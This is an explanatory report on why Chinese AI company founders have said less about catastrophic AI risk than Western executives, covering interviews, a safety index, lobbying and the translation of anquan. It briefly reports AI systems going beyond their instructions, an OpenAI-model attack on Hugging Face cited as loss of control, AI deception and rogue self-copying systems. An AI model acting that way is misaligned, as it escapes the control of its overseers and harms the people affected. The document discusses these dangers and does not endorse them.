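# Why Chinese AI leaders have said less about AI risk than Western ones

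## The question, the people and the proposed explanations

Several heads of leading American artificial intelligence (AI) companies have warned publicly that the technology they are building could escape human control or kill everyone. The founders of China's AI companies have rarely done so. Some Chinese scientists have given such warnings for years, and Chinese officials now use the phrase "loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控), so the contrast is mainly between company leaders. Observers disagree about the reason for it. The Chinese founders may not be worried, or they may be worried but keep quiet.

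Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) quotes the line to argue that Chinese founders write nothing like it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that it "must slow the pace". Two months earlier Tang Jie, a founder of the Beijing company Zhipu, had described his plans in a memo to staff, writing that "One hand reaches higher, challenging the limits of intelligence" while the other would make the results open to everyone. Tang did discuss security in the memo, according to Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies*, but he said it came from broad participation and sharing. According to wallstreet-online's *China ignoriert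 die KI-Warnungen aus den USA*, Ray Von, who founded the Tencent-backed start-up OpenPie, told the broadcaster CNBC that the American debate was exaggerated and that China paid it little attention because US executives had said such things before.

### The companies

Twelve companies come up repeatedly in this comparison. All build or have built frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time, or models not far behind.

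| Company | Base | Best-known voice | Known for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | Sam Altman | ChatGPT and the GPT models |
| Anthropic | United States | Dario Amodei | the Claude models |
| Google DeepMind | Britain and United States | Demis Hassabis | Google's Gemini models |
| xAI | United States | Elon Musk | the Grok models |
| Meta | United States | Mark Zuckerberg | Facebook, and the Llama models |
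| Mistral | France | Arthur Mensch | Europe's best-known model developer |
| DeepSeek | China | Liang Wenfeng | the low-cost R1 model of January 2025 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | Tang Jie | the GLM models |
| Moonshot AI | China | Yang Zhilin | the Kimi models |
| MiniMax | China | Yan Junjie | language and video models |
| Alibaba | China | Eddie Wu | online shopping, and the Qwen models |
| Tencent | China | Pony Ma | WeChat, and the Hunyuan models |

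The six Chinese companies differ considerably. Alibaba and Tencent are internet giants for which AI is one business among many, while the other four are young companies that depend on their models. Zhipu started with state backing, and Tang says its founding principle was that AI should serve national strategic purposes. Zhipu and MiniMax have listed in Hong Kong (Fortune, 2026), so they have public shareholders to consider.

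Their leaders do speak publicly. Tang, Yang and senior researchers from Alibaba and Tencent shared a stage in Beijing in January 2026 and spoke at length about the technical gap with the United States, open and closed models, and how to make money, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Liang, however, rarely grants interviews, as Wang (2026) notes in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, so his saying little about risk is weaker evidence than the same reticence in someone who talks often.

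### What speakers mean by AI risk

People who say AI is dangerous may be thinking of misuse or loss of control. Misuse means that a person uses AI to do harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or designing a biological weapon. Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways people can no longer direct or stop. Chan's example of loss of control is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The two dangers call for different remedies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) ties misuse to the safeguards developers put around a model, and loss of control to how carefully they train it, how well they can see inside it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

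Extinction is the worst outcome either could lead to. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). "Existential risk" is slightly broader, since it also includes a permanent loss of humanity's future without extinction. "Frontier-risk warning" here means any public statement that advanced AI could cause mass harm, loss of control or extinction.

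Both countries have separate worries about job loss and about harm to political or social stability, though their emphasis differs a good deal on stability. According to Chan, Chinese policymakers currently most fear deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that give the "wrong" answer about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, users who become dependent on a chatbot, and unrest that could grow into a movement against the Communist Party.

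Chinese writers have also counted falling behind among the dangers of AI. In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Arcesati and Creemers discussed an article by the Chinese academics Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong. Huang and Yao worried about public opinion, leaks of government data, crime and mass unemployment, but also about a world of AI "haves and have-nots" led by the United States. For someone who reasons this way, a slowdown lowers some risks but may raise the risk of falling behind.

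### Safety, security and *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from attacks and from threats to the state). A translator has to choose one, and either choice can mislead.

Translating *anquan* as "safety" can make a Chinese text seem closer to Western worries than it is. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*. Some Western researchers took it as a sign of consensus on catastrophic risk, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, replied by pointing to a technical standard issued a few months later, to which ten of the signatories had contributed. It requires developers to test their models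 with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly. The tests cover 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values" are listed first. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated an earlier version into English and described it as naming more than 30 "specific safety risks". Some of these, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, are familiar anywhere, while others concern how a chatbot should answer questions about Chinese history and the political system.

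The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so translating it as "security" can hide a concern about AI safety. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) contains parts of an "Artificial Intelligence Security White Paper" from a Chinese government think tank. The title suggests hackers and stolen data, but the passage on the meaning of *anquan* begins with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and soon mentions Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. English speakers would call this a discussion of AI safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, a change that readers will miss if they treat every Chinese document on *anquan* as a censorship rule. Some translators now use both words, as in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

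### What "less vocal" means

The claim that Chinese AI leaders are less vocal about risk is vague until one specifies the risk, the speakers, the language and venue, and the comparison group. The narrow version is that the heads of Chinese frontier companies issue fewer public warnings about frontier risk than the heads of American ones. Warning about risk is also different from asking for a slowdown. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that senior Chinese executives have generally not proposed slower development as a safety measure, but a person can fear loss of control and still think a slowdown is a bad idea.

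In September 2026, Chan wrote something close to the claim that founders and political leaders in China do not warn that AI could end humanity.

The description is fair for founders, but even for them it depends on which risk is meant. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Tang has since said self-improving AI systems will require international cooperation to keep the whole world safe. That remark is about safety, and arguably about control, but not about extinction.

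The statement is much shakier for official texts. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator that registers public AI models, wrote in 2025 that AI might end up "competing with humanity for control", as quoted in Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned in November 2026 that AI could threaten human survival. The statement is wrong as a generalisation about scientists. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* introduces three of the most outspoken, including Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and adds that Western media have covered them less than some others.

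The number of statements counted can also depend on the venue. Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and Tencent all declined to comment when CNBC asked them about the American warnings, but a refusal to an American broadcaster is little evidence of what their leaders say in Chinese, to staff or at a conference in Beijing. The impression also depends on the comparison, since the Chinese founders look quiet next to Altman and Amodei but fairly ordinary next to Zuckerberg, who distanced himself from Amodei's remarks, or President Trump, who called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax.

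### Chips, open models and the party-state

Three features of the Chinese industry turn up in nearly every explanation.

The first proposed explanation is a shortage of computing power. US export controls limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, says in CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* that American companies still appear several months ahead and have more computing power for running their models. Amodei supports the controls, which affects how his warnings are received in Beijing.

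Chinese developers also release many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In July 2026, the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). A developer cannot recall such a model once people have copied it. A company that has built its reputation on giving models away has a commercial reason to argue that openness makes AI safer, though it may also sincerely believe this.

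Another proposed explanation is the authority of the party-state, meaning the Communist Party and the government it directs. Developers must register most new public models and put them through a series of tests before release. The CAC, which handles the registration, also polices what people may publish online. The state's power also extends to business leaders. Wang recalls that Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view after criticising financial regulators, and that the authorities barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while investigating its sale to Meta, which they eventually blocked.

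### Seven explanations

The explanations below overlap, and several could be true at once. All of them are consistent with a founder never mentioning extinction, so silence alone isn't enough to tell which are right. Each explanation therefore comes with something else we would expect to see if it were right.

1. Different beliefs about timing. Chinese developers may simply expect dangerous AI later than Americans do. Chan attributes this to scarce computing power and slower progress. Xu Zhijun, a rotating chairman of the technology group Huawei, has told reporters that Chinese AI may not yet be capable enough to create the catastrophic risks that US companies fear, as Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, recounts. In that case founders should begin to warn as their own models reach dangerous capabilities.

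2. The catch-up incentive. A developer that is behind has a reason to speed up and to avoid talk that might slow it down, whatever its founder privately believes. Reticence should then go with a company's position in the race and not with its nationality, and Western companies that trail should warn less than the leaders do.

3. The cost of speaking. People may expect punishment for a public statement that the state dislikes. Wang cites Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, who criticised a planned national digital identity system and had her posts deleted and her account suspended. If fear of this kind keeps founders quiet, they should say more in private, abroad or anonymously than they do in public at home.

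4. The view that large questions belong to the state. On this account no threat is needed. Founders build the technology, and the party-state decides what it is for and what limits it must obey. Some people also trust the state to handle an emergency: The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) imagines Beijing answering a rogue AI by pulling the plug and shutting down the internet. One would expect such founders to avoid grand promises about the future of civilisation as much as grand warnings. Fear of punishment gives them much less reason to hold back the promises.

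5. A business focus on applications. Chinese companies compete to put AI into shops, hospitals and phones, while several American ones have organised themselves around artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. The Star's *Where are China’s AI doomers?* draws this contrast. Someone who sells software to factories will worry first about wrong answers. But DeepSeek and Zhipu both say they are pursuing AGI, as Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reports, and on this explanation they should sound more alarmed than companies that mainly sell applications.

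6. Distrust of the motives behind US warnings. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told Lin that Amodei's call for China to slow down looks hypocritical from there, since he favours the export controls that already hold China back. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, goes further and describes the defining of AI risk as "a new form of power". If distrust is what matters, the same warning should get a better hearing when it comes from someone with no product to sell and no chip policy to defend.

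7. Culture and the experience of rapid modernisation. The technology writer Afra Wang, whom The Star quotes, tells of a grandmother who once walked five hours to buy a clock and now shops online while delivery drones pass over her flat. To people with such memories AI can look like one more improvement. Jordan Schneider, who edits ChinaTalk, comes at it from the other side: in Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, he suggests that the science fiction American developers read when they were young shaped how they talk about AI. An outlook with roots this deep should extend well beyond boardrooms, to students, office workers and scientists who have no company to protect, and it should change slowly.

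## What company heads and officials in the United States and Europe have said

Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have given most of the warnings that people have in mind when they call Western AI leaders outspoken. Many other heads of large Western technology companies have called the danger remote or exaggerated, or have hardly mentioned it. Politicians in London and Brussels began speaking of catastrophe in 2023, but by 2025 they were talking mostly about growth and security.

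### The four who warn

Musk's warnings began earliest, in 2014, when he called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" and asked for regulatory oversight, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, collects executives' remarks as evidence for grading their companies. Musk told US senators in September 2023 that the chance of AI killing everyone was "above zero". In 2024 he put the chance of AI going bad at 10 to 20 per cent, and in spring 2026 he told the jury in his lawsuit against Altman that AI "could kill us all". xAI doesn't discuss extreme risks in its corporate communications, so these warnings are Musk's and not really the company's.

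Altman's warnings about AI have softened. In 2015 he called superhuman AI the greatest threat to humanity and said it would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". Early in 2023 he spoke of "lights out for all of us", and later that year he urged the Senate to require federal licences and outside audits. In 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. In an essay that year he predicted that living through the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would "feel impressive but manageable".

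OpenAI continued to discuss AI risk. The Future of Life Institute cites a company statement from November 2025 that treats the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic, and a 2026 policy paper that proposes "containment playbooks" for rogue systems that can copy themselves. But at a summit in India in February 2026, Altman argued that people would probably need superintelligence to work out how to govern it. Someone who read only his remarks from the middle of 2025 might well have considered him an optimist.

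Hassabis's public statements have been more consistent and milder. He has said that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. He has also said that he worries about AI systems that deceive people, which he calls "incredibly dangerous". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said it was unclear how controllable superintelligence would be.

Amodei told Congress in 2023 that within two or three years AI could help people make biological weapons. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 19,000-word essay warning of such weapons, of AI escaping human control and of millions of people losing their jobs, as Ta Nea's *«Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη θα καθορίζει τον τρόπο που ψηφίζουμε»* (2026) recounts. The Future of Life Institute reports that he puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25 per cent.

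In February 2026, however, his company, Anthropic, weakened the policy that sets out when it would hold a model back. It replaced several binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a similar retreat at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

By June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Hassabis had said he would support a pause. All three attached heavy conditions. According to the Future of Life Institute, a pause would begin only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify. No company offered to go first. So even before September 2026, the American proposals depended on what Chinese companies would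 do.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

The best-known Western warning is a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023).

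The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that deliberately leaves out how AI might cause extinction, how likely that is and what anyone should do. Its preamble explains that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text might help them do so. A company head could sign without accepting a pause, a licence or any other restriction, so a signature is good evidence only that the signer was willing to be associated with the worry.

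The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as signatories. Several co-founders of their companies also signed the statement, as did scientists, including professors at Chinese universities. No leader of Meta signed. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, did, but CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon. The Future of Life Institute lists two co-founders of xAI as signatories but not Musk, who had signed a different letter two months earlier calling for a pause in AI development.

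The heads of the three laboratories that then led the field were therefore willing to say "extinction" in public. The chief executives of most companies that sell cloud computing, advertising, phones and chips were not on the list.

### Executives who play the risk down

In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said he lay awake over the thought of "an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI", perhaps a hostile government or a company. He thought the concern about biological weapons made sense, but he described deception by AI systems as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks" and said Meta concentrated on the risks it could see today. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called the wider discussion a "moral panic", and Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, called the idea of existential risk "complete B.S.", according to the Future of Life Institute.

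Meta has since shifted somewhat. LeCun left in November 2025, and Alexandr Wang now runs the company's superintelligence work. Wang had earlier co-written a paper warning that such systems could help rogue actors engineer bioweapons and hack critical infrastructure. The Future of Life Institute notes that Meta has put more emphasis on catastrophic risk since he arrived.

Google employs both Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, but the two men talk differently about AI risk. Pichai told an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that "The biggest risk could be missing out". A year later, the risks he spoke of were the digital divide and changes to people's jobs. He has also praised recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, as a way to speed up creation, while Anthropic's leaders describe it as a possible route to losing control. The difference between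 Hassabis and Pichai might come from their jobs, since Hassabis runs a research laboratory and Pichai answers to Google's shareholders and advertisers. Country and culture can't explain it, because both men work for the same company.

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI, told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology, and compared it to a microwave oven. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he argued that openness makes AI safer, because outside researchers can audit an open model, find its weak points and build defences. He added that a world with one dominant model would be fragile. Tang Jie of Zhipu made a similar argument to his staff the same month. Like Tang, Huang has a commercial reason to make it, since Nvidia sells chips to those who train or run open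 models.

In Europe, Arthur Mensch, a former DeepMind engineer who co-founded Mistral in 2023, has been dismissive of AI risk for as long as he has run the company. During the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act in November 2023, he objected to rules for general-purpose models and wanted governments to regulate their uses instead. He compared the models to the programming language C, which nobody regulates just because some people write malware in it (Willison, 2023).

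In April 2024 Mensch told *The New York Times* that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God," and that as a strong atheist he did not believe in AGI. *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI* (Hogg, 2024) notes that he was also asking for light regulation in Europe, which might explain some of his motivation. In another interview that year he called the discussion of existential risk "ill defined" and said there was little scientific evidence for it.

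In February 2026 he told *Le Monde* and France Inter that the warnings were mostly distraction tactics, that extreme risks remained science fiction, and that the real danger was AI's influence on how people think and vote. Ta Nea reports that he said the companies talking about extinction also own the tools with that influence. In October he conceded that AI agents had gone beyond their instructions in recent incidents, but he blamed poor design and supervision. He said that AI "is still software" and that operators can switch it off, in remarks carried in Spanish by ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026). His main worry was now that two or three companies would control the technology, leaving Europe to import it.

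A Chinese founder could have said almost everything Mensch said, including that the American warnings serve American companies, that the machines can be unplugged, and that depending on a foreign supplier is the greater danger. No one suggests that Mensch speaks under threat from the French state. But his company, Mistral, trails the American leaders and releases open models, as the Chinese companies do, and this matters for the catch-up explanation.

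### How one index graded the companies

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most systematic attempt to compare what companies say about extreme risk. Its July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six groups. One indicator, "Extreme-Risk Transparency & Engagement", rates companies on how often, how specifically and how prominently they and their leaders publicly recognise that AI could cause catastrophic harm, and on whether they raise the subject themselves. Official blogs, testimony, interviews and signed statements count, while technical papers and formal safety frameworks fall under other indicators.

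The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then read the material and gave letter grades for each group of indicators as a whole, with no fixed weights, so no company has a grade for communication alone. The closest is the grade for "Information Sharing", a group of ten indicators that includes communication.

| Company | What the index found about its talk of extreme risk | Information sharing | Overall |
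|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | among the most consistent and proactive | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | sometimes raises it; Altman has grown more optimistic | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | DeepMind's leaders raise it regularly, Google's do not | B- | C |
| Meta | muted for years, more emphasis since 2025 | D+ | D+ |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | the company does not; its leaders increasingly do | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | rarely | D | D- |
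| xAI | the company does not; Musk does | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Liang rarely speaks; researchers engage a little more | D- | F |
| Mistral | rarely mentions it; its leaders dismiss it | D- | F |

The three Chinese companies are in the lower half of the ranking, but so are an American and a French company. Zhipu, Alibaba and xAI have the same grade for information sharing. Mistral and DeepSeek tie for last on that measure, and Mistral is last overall.

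Earlier editions showed a larger gap between Chinese and Western companies. The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) covered seven companies and gave failing overall grades only to Zhipu and DeepSeek. Chinese companies again had the lowest overall grades in the December 2025 edition, The Independent reported. Some of the apparent gap arose because these editions did not yet include Mistral, the Western company most like the Chinese ones.

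The findings on DeepSeek deserve some caution. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute wrote that the company and its leadership did not discuss extreme risks at all. By December it saw DeepSeek's researchers and policy staff engaging more. The institute's evidence was a researcher's warning, largely about jobs, and a talk on ethical guardrails by the head of AI governance, neither of which is obviously about catastrophe. The same entry cites a Reuters report that Beijing told DeepSeek not to engage with the media without approval. A low grade could therefore mean either that the founder has nothing to say or that officials have told him to keep quiet.

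The index has other limits. The Future of Life Institute wants it to create "reputational pressure", and David Krueger, one of the seven graders, initiated the 2023 extinction statement. An executive who calls existential risk speculative will do badly on the index for it. Under two of the ten information-sharing indicators, companies get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a statement it organised against building superintelligence. Others concern a G7 reporting process and a European code of practice, which Chinese companies have less reason to join. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the framework does not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

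The evidence on China may also be incomplete. The entry on Anthropic's communication runs to several paragraphs, while the one on Alibaba is a single sentence. Alibaba's leaders may have said that little, but the sources cited for the Chinese companies' statements are nearly all in English. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because they deal with regulators through other channels, and it gave its graders a summary of Chinese rules for that reason.

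Krueger thinks the Americans say too little. He welcomed their talk of a coordinated pause but complained that "they're still not telling people how urgent the risk is", according to the Future of Life Institute.

### Officials from Bletchley to summer 2026

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the extinction statement in September 2023, within four months of its publication, according to *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). Moments later, she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up for themselves. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who works for AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that monitors automated decision-making, notes that European and American documents on AI risk from a few years earlier had never listed the collapse of society.

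That November the British government held the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union backed its declaration that frontier AI needed international attention. Hajdari recalls that China was one of the signatories.

The tone had changed by the Paris summit of February 2025. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation. Amodei, by contrast, called the event a "missed opportunity" because he wanted more urgency. The same month, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In Brussels, competitiveness became the main theme, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. Kayser-Bril accuses von der Leyen of pushing to weaken much of the Act well before then.

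In 2026 the US government promoted AI abroad and showed little interest in "AI safety", but it was willing to restrict particular models over the danger of misuse when it could treat that danger as a security matter. In April Anthropic had given Mythos, a model very good at finding security holes in software, only to a few trusted organisations. NDTV reports that the US government barred the company from releasing it to foreigners on 12 June and lifted the ban on 30 June. The Commerce Department also ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, within days of its public release, citing national security. According to the Future of Life Institute, similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model.

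Hajdari describes a cable of 16 July 2026 in which Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told American diplomats to counter talk of a US "kill switch" in exported technology, to present American AI as the best available, and to describe attempts to build rival systems from scratch as a waste of money. That month more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to help pace the industry. A Chinese official watching the United States that summer would have seen company heads and their staff warning of disaster while the State Department promoted their products.

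### What the warnings are used for

A frontier-risk warning usually comes with a request, and the same danger has supported quite different ones.

Warnings about AI risk have most obviously supported calls for regulation. Musk asked for oversight in 2014, and Altman proposed licences in his 2023 testimony. Warnings about misuse have also supported export controls, since anyone who believes a powerful model could help build weapons has a reason to keep advanced chips from a rival state. Amodei holds both views. In January 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 had impressed the industry, he published an essay arguing that chip controls had become even more important.

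Warnings can also win trust for the company that issues them. In an October 2025 statement recorded by the Future of Life Institute, Amodei listed making useful products and "speaking honestly about risks and benefits" among the things Anthropic was founded to do. That commitment may appeal to a bank or hospital choosing a supplier. Wang of Meta has said openly that nobody will hire Meta to build an AI that knows them intimately unless it does so responsibly.

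Other warnings have been made against particular competitors. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell closed models, warned about cheaper Chinese open-weight ones, and one OpenAI executive spoke of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Huang defended the Chinese models as "excellent" and that a group of American start-ups pleaded with the White House not to restrict them. One founder predicted that restrictions would immediately put hundreds of companies out of business. Musk was suing the head of a competing company when he told jurors that AI could kill everyone.

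This gives Chinese suspicion of American motives some basis, but it doesn't make a warning false. A person can believe that AI is dangerous and also notice that saying so hurts a competitor.

### The charge that the warnings are marketing

On the day the extinction statement appeared, the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) also asked whether it was a marketing ploy. This suspicion has several versions, and the evidence supports some better than others.

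One explanation for Western companies' warnings about AI is that they make the companies' products seem powerful, which attracts investors. Another is that large companies want strict rules because they can afford to comply and smaller rivals cannot. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, has argued this repeatedly. In autumn 2026 he added that the American debate had served as cover for his competitors' negligence, according to *Arthur Mensch, PDG de Mistral AI, accuse les grandes entreprises mondiales*.

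Kayser-Bril makes a more careful case about distraction. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI companies, he argues, point to an enormous future harm, so that discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information look small beside it and only the technology's makers seem qualified to control it. He notes that some of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 kept building AI. He thinks it more likely that company heads saw how well the story worked and kept promoting it than that they conspired. But he somewhat oversimplifies the story's origins. He says the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published the May 2023 statement, but a nonprofit published it, and many of the signatories were academics with no AI company to promote.

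The heads of the largest technology companies who did not sign the warning about extinction mostly played down the danger, which is the best argument against the claim that frightening people is good for business. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018. Their companies, together with those of Zuckerberg, Pichai and Huang, account for much of the money in the industry. These companies sell AI to cautious customers and would rather that legislators left them alone, so they have an obvious reason to be reassuring.

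The companies' lobbying counts against the theory that they want strict rules. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Musk supported it. OpenAI later opposed a milder California law, SB 53, and the Future of Life Institute's graders also criticised the company for reversing its position on Illinois legislation within a month and for its connection to a political fund called Leading the Future. These measures dealt with the catastrophes that OpenAI's leaders had warned about. A company using fear of catastrophe to win favourable rules would presumably have welcomed at least one of them. The lobbying also counts against the distraction theory, at least in its simple form, because OpenAI resisted rules on future dangers as well as present ones.

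The timing of the warnings also supports the view that they were sincere, although less than defenders of that view think. Musk warned about AI nine years before he founded xAI, and Altman's bleakest statements date from 2015, when OpenAI had no product to advertise. Altman became more cheerful as his company grew, which suggests that alarm had begun to hurt the business. A cynic could reply that fear helped OpenAI attract money and talented staff while it was small, and that Altman dropped the subject once it got in the way. Altman's career fits either account, but Amodei's fits the cynical one less well, because his warnings grew sharper as Anthropic became richer.

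Anthropic has built its name on being the careful company, so it could profit from a fear of AI that would hurt a chipmaker like Nvidia. The silence of giants like Nvidia and Microsoft shows that warning is not the industry's natural sales pitch, but a particular company may still warn for commercial reasons. Stronger evidence of sincerity would be a company losing something by acting on its stated worries. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract early in 2026 when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, but the issues were autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. That same month, Anthropic loosened its own commitments on extinction risk, the subject of its loudest warnings.

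## What Chinese company leaders have said

Since 2024, the heads of American AI laboratories have published long essays on where the technology is going and what might go wrong. In September 2026, Michael Parekh, who writes a newsletter on the industry, compared fourteen voices, four of them Chinese, in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). He looked at the danger each one named, the remedy, the timeline and who should decide. He concluded that China was not writing the same kind of essays. None of his Chinese entries gave a timeline.

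Parekh is right that the American kind of essay has no real Chinese counterpart, but Chinese company leaders have said more than Parekh's comparison suggests, and some have given timelines. The most complete records are of statements by Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek; Chen Deli, a senior researcher there; and Tang Jie of Zhipu.

### Liang Wenfeng's interviews of 2023 and 2024

Liang gave his first public interview in more than a decade of business in May 2023, just after his hedge fund, High-Flyer, set up DeepSeek. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, Yu (2023) asked him why a fund would spend its money on large models. Liang said he was curious. He suspected that human thinking might be a process of weaving language, and that if so, human-like AGI might emerge from language models. He compared the spending to buying a piano for a family that is eager to play.

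The only bad outcome he mentioned was that a few people and companies might monopolise the technology. The interview appeared on 23 May, one week before the extinction statement.

Liang spoke to the same journalist again in July 2024, after DeepSeek had started a price war among Chinese developers. He told Yu that AGI could take two, five or ten years, but would in any case happen in our lifetimes. He said nothing about what could go wrong. In the introduction to its English translation, the newsletter ChinaTalk wrote that DeepSeek's mission statement mentioned only curiosity, not safety or the stakes for humanity.

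Yu didn't ask Liang about danger in either interview. She asked about money, chips, hiring, competitors and the doors of the meeting rooms. Liang gives one interview a year and wasn't asked about extinction, so his silence doesn't mean he refused to discuss it. But he did bring up other large subjects, such as China's habit of copying foreign technology, so the interviews are modest evidence that danger was not on his mind.

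### Liang's talk to investors

A much longer record appeared in July 2026, when a transcript of Liang's online meeting with investors began to circulate in China. DeepSeek was raising outside money for the first time, about 50 billion yuan (US$7.4 billion), and Liang talked and took questions for about four hours. The meeting probably took place around May, since he mentions a model released at the end of April and expects the next one at the end of June.

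The Low Down (2026), a newsletter that translated some of the answers into English, warns that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the transcript. The state-owned outlet Yicai nevertheless reported the meeting as genuine, according to The Standard.

The full Chinese transcript of the talk, which the financial site Gelonghui carries, contains no discussion of safety, misuse, loss of control or alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Liang did not give the talk in public, so he might be expected to have said more about AI's dangers if fear of officials were keeping him quiet. When he speaks of risk, he means business risk. The biggest, he says, is that his staff might leave, and the share options from the new funding have largely dealt with that. The closest he comes to discussing a fault in the technology is hallucination, the tendency of models to make things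 up, which he calls mostly a product problem and not a priority.

Liang did talk about AI developing its own successors, the prospect that worries many American researchers most. He described progress towards AGI as a staircase. Models first learned to reason step by step, and in 2026 they were learning to act as agents. Next they would have to learn continually, as a new employee does in the first two months of a job. After that a model could do everything people do, including develop its own next version. He said people call this point a singularity, but he expected a long and gradual change. When an investor asked whether there would be a tipping point, he said no, but added that progress might stop being linear once AI sped up AI research.

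Liang liked the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors, because it would save work. In his view, such models could also develop robots, and DeepSeek's staff would not have to work overtime.

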